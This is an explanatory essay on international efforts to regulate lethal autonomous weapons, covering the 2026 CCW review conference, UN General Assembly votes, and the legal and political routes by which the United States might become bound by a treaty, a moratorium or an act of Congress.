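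A treaty could also reduce the risk to its members by allowing them to retaliate. When the United States joined the 1925 ban on using poison gas, in 1975, it reserved the right to respond with chemical weapons if an enemy used them first. A similar reservation would let it answer a Russian swarm with autonomous weapons of its own. But the army would have to develop and test those weapons in advance, which would undermine a ban on development.

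### Does the objection count against the pledge too?

Directive 3000.09 restrains the United States but not Russia or China. While American officials spend months on senior reviews and realistic tests, a rival can send an untested drone to the front. If one-sided restraint is too dangerous under a treaty, it seems too dangerous under a directive as well.

Defenders of the pledge can fairly answer that it bans no class of weapon and that the Pentagon can waive the reviews when a war starts. But the pledge avoids the strategic objection mainly because it requires the United States to give up so little, and for the same reason it offers civilians and foreign governments less protection.

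Some restraint, such as realistic testing, benefits the country that exercises it, so the United States should exercise it whether or not Russia does. The objection that rivals won't show the same restraint matters only when a rule stops an army from using a weapon that works well. In that case, a treaty has one advantage over a unilateral promise, because it requires other countries to give something up in return.

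The United States has tried one-sided restraint before. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world. The treaty had no inspections, and the cheating continued for years. Yet the United States did not rebuild its own arsenal after the Soviet programme became public, because it had other ways to deter an attack and had never found germs very useful in battle. Drones that hunt people may be more useful, and an enemy could use them every day without risking nuclear war.

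## Where do the talks stand, and how could the United States be bound?

There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. On November 21, 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave their experts two more years to write an "instrument" and left open whether it will be binding. The United States can veto a binding result in that forum. Other governments could still make a treaty elsewhere, but the United States could decline to join it.

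### Twelve years of talks

The talks began with informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch. The formal expert group first met in 2017, and in 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons. At the 2021 review conference, many governments wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but they couldn't get consensus.

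In 2023 the parties told the group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch government briefing for diplomats, and the parties hoped the group would finish a year early. The group took the full three years and adopted the weakened elements in September 2026.

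### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly can't make binding law on weapons, but its votes show how the American position has changed. In its First Committee, which handles disarmament, the United States voted for resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. The committee approved the first by 164 votes to 5, according to the United Nations, and the second by 161 to 3, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). On November 6, 2025, the United States joined Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against a third, which passed by 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to the official United Nations record.

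The full Assembly adopted that resolution on December 1 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The additional votes in favour came from countries that had not voted in the committee, and only Burundi changed its position, from abstaining to voting against.

The resolution that received 156 votes, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), only asks the CCW parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations", so a vote for it was not a vote for a treaty. Campaigners who wanted a treaty found it "extremely disappointing", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). When the committee voted separately on the paragraph containing that request, support fell to 135.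 Japan and South Korea, both American allies, were among the 13 states that abstained.

The record of separate votes also shows that the United States objected more to the process than to the principle of a human role in the use of force. It voted for the paragraph that calls for a "comprehensive and inclusive multilateral approach", but against the one on future negotiations and even against putting the subject on the next year's agenda. No country asked for a separate vote on the paragraph that stresses "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force".

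In October 2026 the committee approved another resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. How the United States voted is unconfirmed.

### Who is ready to negotiate?

Joint statements are better evidence of support for a treaty, because governments sign them to ask for something specific. In a paper to the CCW (2025), 42 parties, including France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan, called the experts' draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations". By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate from that draft, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).

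On October 22 a group of 50 states led by Ireland went further and proposed a timetable. Experts would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. The United Kingdom did not sign the proposal.

Support shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that have at some point favoured a binding instrument. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign counted 98 that supported one or were open to it, Jurist reports. Just over 70 were ready to negotiate from the existing draft, and 50 signed up to a timetable. Part of the drop reflects who takes part in the Geneva talks, but the count of 130 could be accurate even if a treaty is not near.

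### What the conference decided

The review conference opened on November 16, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed, though its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty. At first, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and on Friday night the majority gradually gave up the commitment to a protocol.

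At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft text was a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The promise of a treaty had been dropped. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The talks ended just before five, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

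Under the decision, the Group of Governmental Experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group will also recommend whether to adopt the result as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the parties will decide after the drafting ends, according to Jurist. This is a small advance on the old mandate, under which the experts were to write only elements of an instrument. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called it a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

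| | Time allowed | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| US proposal, November 4 | Five years | Non-binding |
| Irish-led group of 50 states | 25 days of talks in 2027 | Binding protocol |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | One year | Binding protocol |
| Decision of November 21 | Two years | Undecided |

Peru had also proposed a binding protocol. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. That is only partly true for the United States, which got neither the five years it wanted nor a promise that the text would be non-binding. But it kept its veto, which may matter more. The CCW parties usually hold their annual meeting in November, so the Trump administration, whose term ends in January 2029, would probably still be in office when they choose the legal form. If the work ran a year late, its successor would be in office instead.

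The United States lobbied hard before the November conference. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that Washington had formally approached at least six countries to ask for their support on the experts' draft in September. By most accounts, however, Russia was the country that refused in the last hours of the conference. It is unclear whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock text if Russia had.

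### Four routes to a treaty

| Route | What it needs | Could Washington block it? |
|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol from the expert group | No formal objection from any of the 128 parties | Yes |
| Conference under Article 8 of the CCW | 65 parties to call it, then adoption of a text, probably by consensus | Not the conference, but probably the protocol |
| General Assembly process | A majority of votes, or two-thirds if the Assembly treats the question as important | No |
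| Separate treaty | A group of willing governments and a host | No |

Article 8, the least familiar of these, lets any party propose a new protocol in writing. The UN secretary-general then asks the other parties for their views, and if a majority agrees, he must convene a conference open to every state. Since 66 parties have said they are ready to negotiate, supporters seem to have one more than they need. But some of those parties may not be willing to bypass the United States and Russia, and if two of them held back, supporters would lose their majority.

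The article also requires the conference to adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. American lawyers would surely argue that a new protocol needs consensus too. Supporters could dispute that reading, but they might win the right to hold a conference and still face the same veto when they tried to adopt the protocol.

No country has a veto in the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade, so the treaty's supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly could also start negotiations itself, as it did in 2016 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. By October 2025 that treaty had 74 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons.

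Governments could instead negotiate outside the UN. Canada led such talks on anti-personnel mines, and Norway led them on cluster munitions. The United States attended the final mine negotiations in 1997, asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and left when it didn't get them. The other governments continued without it. Løvold thinks that states serious about rules on autonomous weapons will now have to take a similar route.

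The United States is therefore least likely to join a treaty negotiated through a route it cannot block. Even if it stayed out, such a treaty would affect it through its allies' obligations and through stigma, and the terms might be stricter without American objections. A CCW protocol would be weaker, but the American armed forces would have helped to write it, and the Senate might be more willing to approve it.

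### What would bind the United States?

A president's signature on a treaty would bind the United States to very little. A state that has signed a treaty should not defeat the treaty's purpose while deciding whether to ratify, but it doesn't have to carry the treaty out. The United States signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, and the Senate rejected it three years later. In 2025, according to the United Nations record, the United States cast the only vote against a resolution supporting that treaty. It also signed the arms trade treaty, but President Trump announced in 2019 that he was withdrawing the signature.

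To ratify a treaty, a president needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can block the treaty. A president probably couldn't avoid this vote by calling the treaty an executive agreement, because a 1961 law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for agreements that limit American weapons in a militarily significant way. An act of Congress needs smaller majorities, though, and Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms with the Soviet Union that way, by a joint resolution.

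The Senate can also attach reservations, which exclude or change part of a treaty for the country that makes them. When the United States joined the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons in 2009, it reserved the right to use these weapons against military targets among civilians if it judged that they would do less harm than the alternatives. Several European governments objected that the reservation was contrary to the protocol's purpose.

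A reservation on the same model would suit the American argument about autonomous weapons. The United States could accept a ban on weapons that target people, except where it judged that such a weapon would kill fewer civilians than artillery. A commander could then rely on the exception to release a swarm over a trench line, and nobody outside the Pentagon could check the judgment. The CCW permits reservations compatible with its purpose. The treaties on mines, cluster munitions and chemical weapons forbid them, and the drafters of a separate treaty would probably do the same.

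The United States could also become bound without joining a treaty. Customary international law forms from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and it binds even countries that never signed a treaty on the subject. But a state that objects openly and consistently while a rule is forming, known as a persistent objector, is not bound by it. This exception doesn't apply to a few fundamental rules, such as the ban on genocide, and a state can't use it to avoid a rule that already exists, such as distinction.

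American diplomats have opposed a ban in speeches and working papers for years, so the United States would have a strong claim to be a persistent objector. It may never need that claim, because a customary ban may not form. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to find a customary ban on nuclear weapons, despite repeated condemnations by the General Assembly, partly because the nuclear powers and their allies still relied on deterrence. A customary ban on autonomous weapons would face the same obstacle if the states that build them kept objecting.

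A government can also bind itself by a public promise if it intends the promise to be legally binding. In 1974 the same court held that France had done this when its leaders announced an end to nuclear tests in the atmosphere. An American president could make such a promise about weapons that target people, but nothing in the current pledge comes close to one.

### A narrower ban

A general treaty is unlikely soon, but the United States might accept something narrower, most obviously a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons alone. The ICRC, Stop Killer Robots, Sri Lanka and the Holy See all want such weapons banned, though the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want the ban to be part of a wider treaty. A ban on these weapons alone would let the United States keep its missile defences and its drones that hunt vehicles. It would also be easier to explain to the Senate than a long list of rules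 on control and predictability.

Negotiators in Geneva have hardly begun to discuss a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots complained in August that governments had not addressed these weapons. Supporters would have to add the ban to a text that the United States and Russia have just spent months cutting. They might do better to offer something in exchange, such as dropping some of the limits on weapons that attack objects, but the ICRC and many governments would be reluctant to give those up.

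### A pause

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN investigator, proposed a moratorium under which each government would stop testing, producing, transferring and using lethal autonomous robots until the world had agreed on a framework for them. Governments were doing little of this at the time, but a general moratorium now would require Ukraine to give up some of its newest drones in the middle of a war, which it would refuse to do.

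A pause limited to weapons that search for people is more realistic. The United States could announce one without a treaty, set an end date and see whether others followed. It would lose little if such weapons are still as unreliable as the evidence suggests. However, a president could end the pause as easily as start it. If the pause covered testing, the Pentagon would also learn less about defending against these weapons.

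### An understanding with China

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons shows that the two governments can agree on wording about human control. In *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 paper for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a more practical agreement on incidents between autonomous military vehicles. It would be modelled on the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for encounters at sea. It might cover how drones signal what they are about to do, how close they may come to a foreign ship, and whom to call when one acts unexpectedly.

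This would address the danger of two navies' drones starting a fight that nobody ordered. Each side could see for itself, without inspectors, whether the other was following the rules. Because it would be a set of operating rules, it probably wouldn't need a Senate vote. But it would do almost nothing to protect civilians in war zones, and it would leave out Russia, which is using these weapons now.

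### An act of Congress

Of these options, only a statute would bind the United States without anyone else's consent. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, fewer than a treaty needs, and members can attach it to the annual defence act. Senators Coons, Reed and Kelly were among those who proposed laws in 2026, but the committee draft that resulted from their work did not ban weapons that target people.

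Congress could write such a ban and address the worry about rivals in the same law. For instance, the ban could expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, or the president could suspend it by certifying publicly that an enemy was using the weapons against American troops. Such a ban would be harder to avoid than the directive, which allows a waiver.

Other countries can also copy a law of this kind. In 1992, at the urging of Senator Patrick Leahy, Congress banned exports of anti-personnel mines for one year, and then kept extending the ban. Other governments adopted export bans of their own, and by 1997 most of the world's governments had agreed on a treaty to ban the mines, though the United States never joined it.
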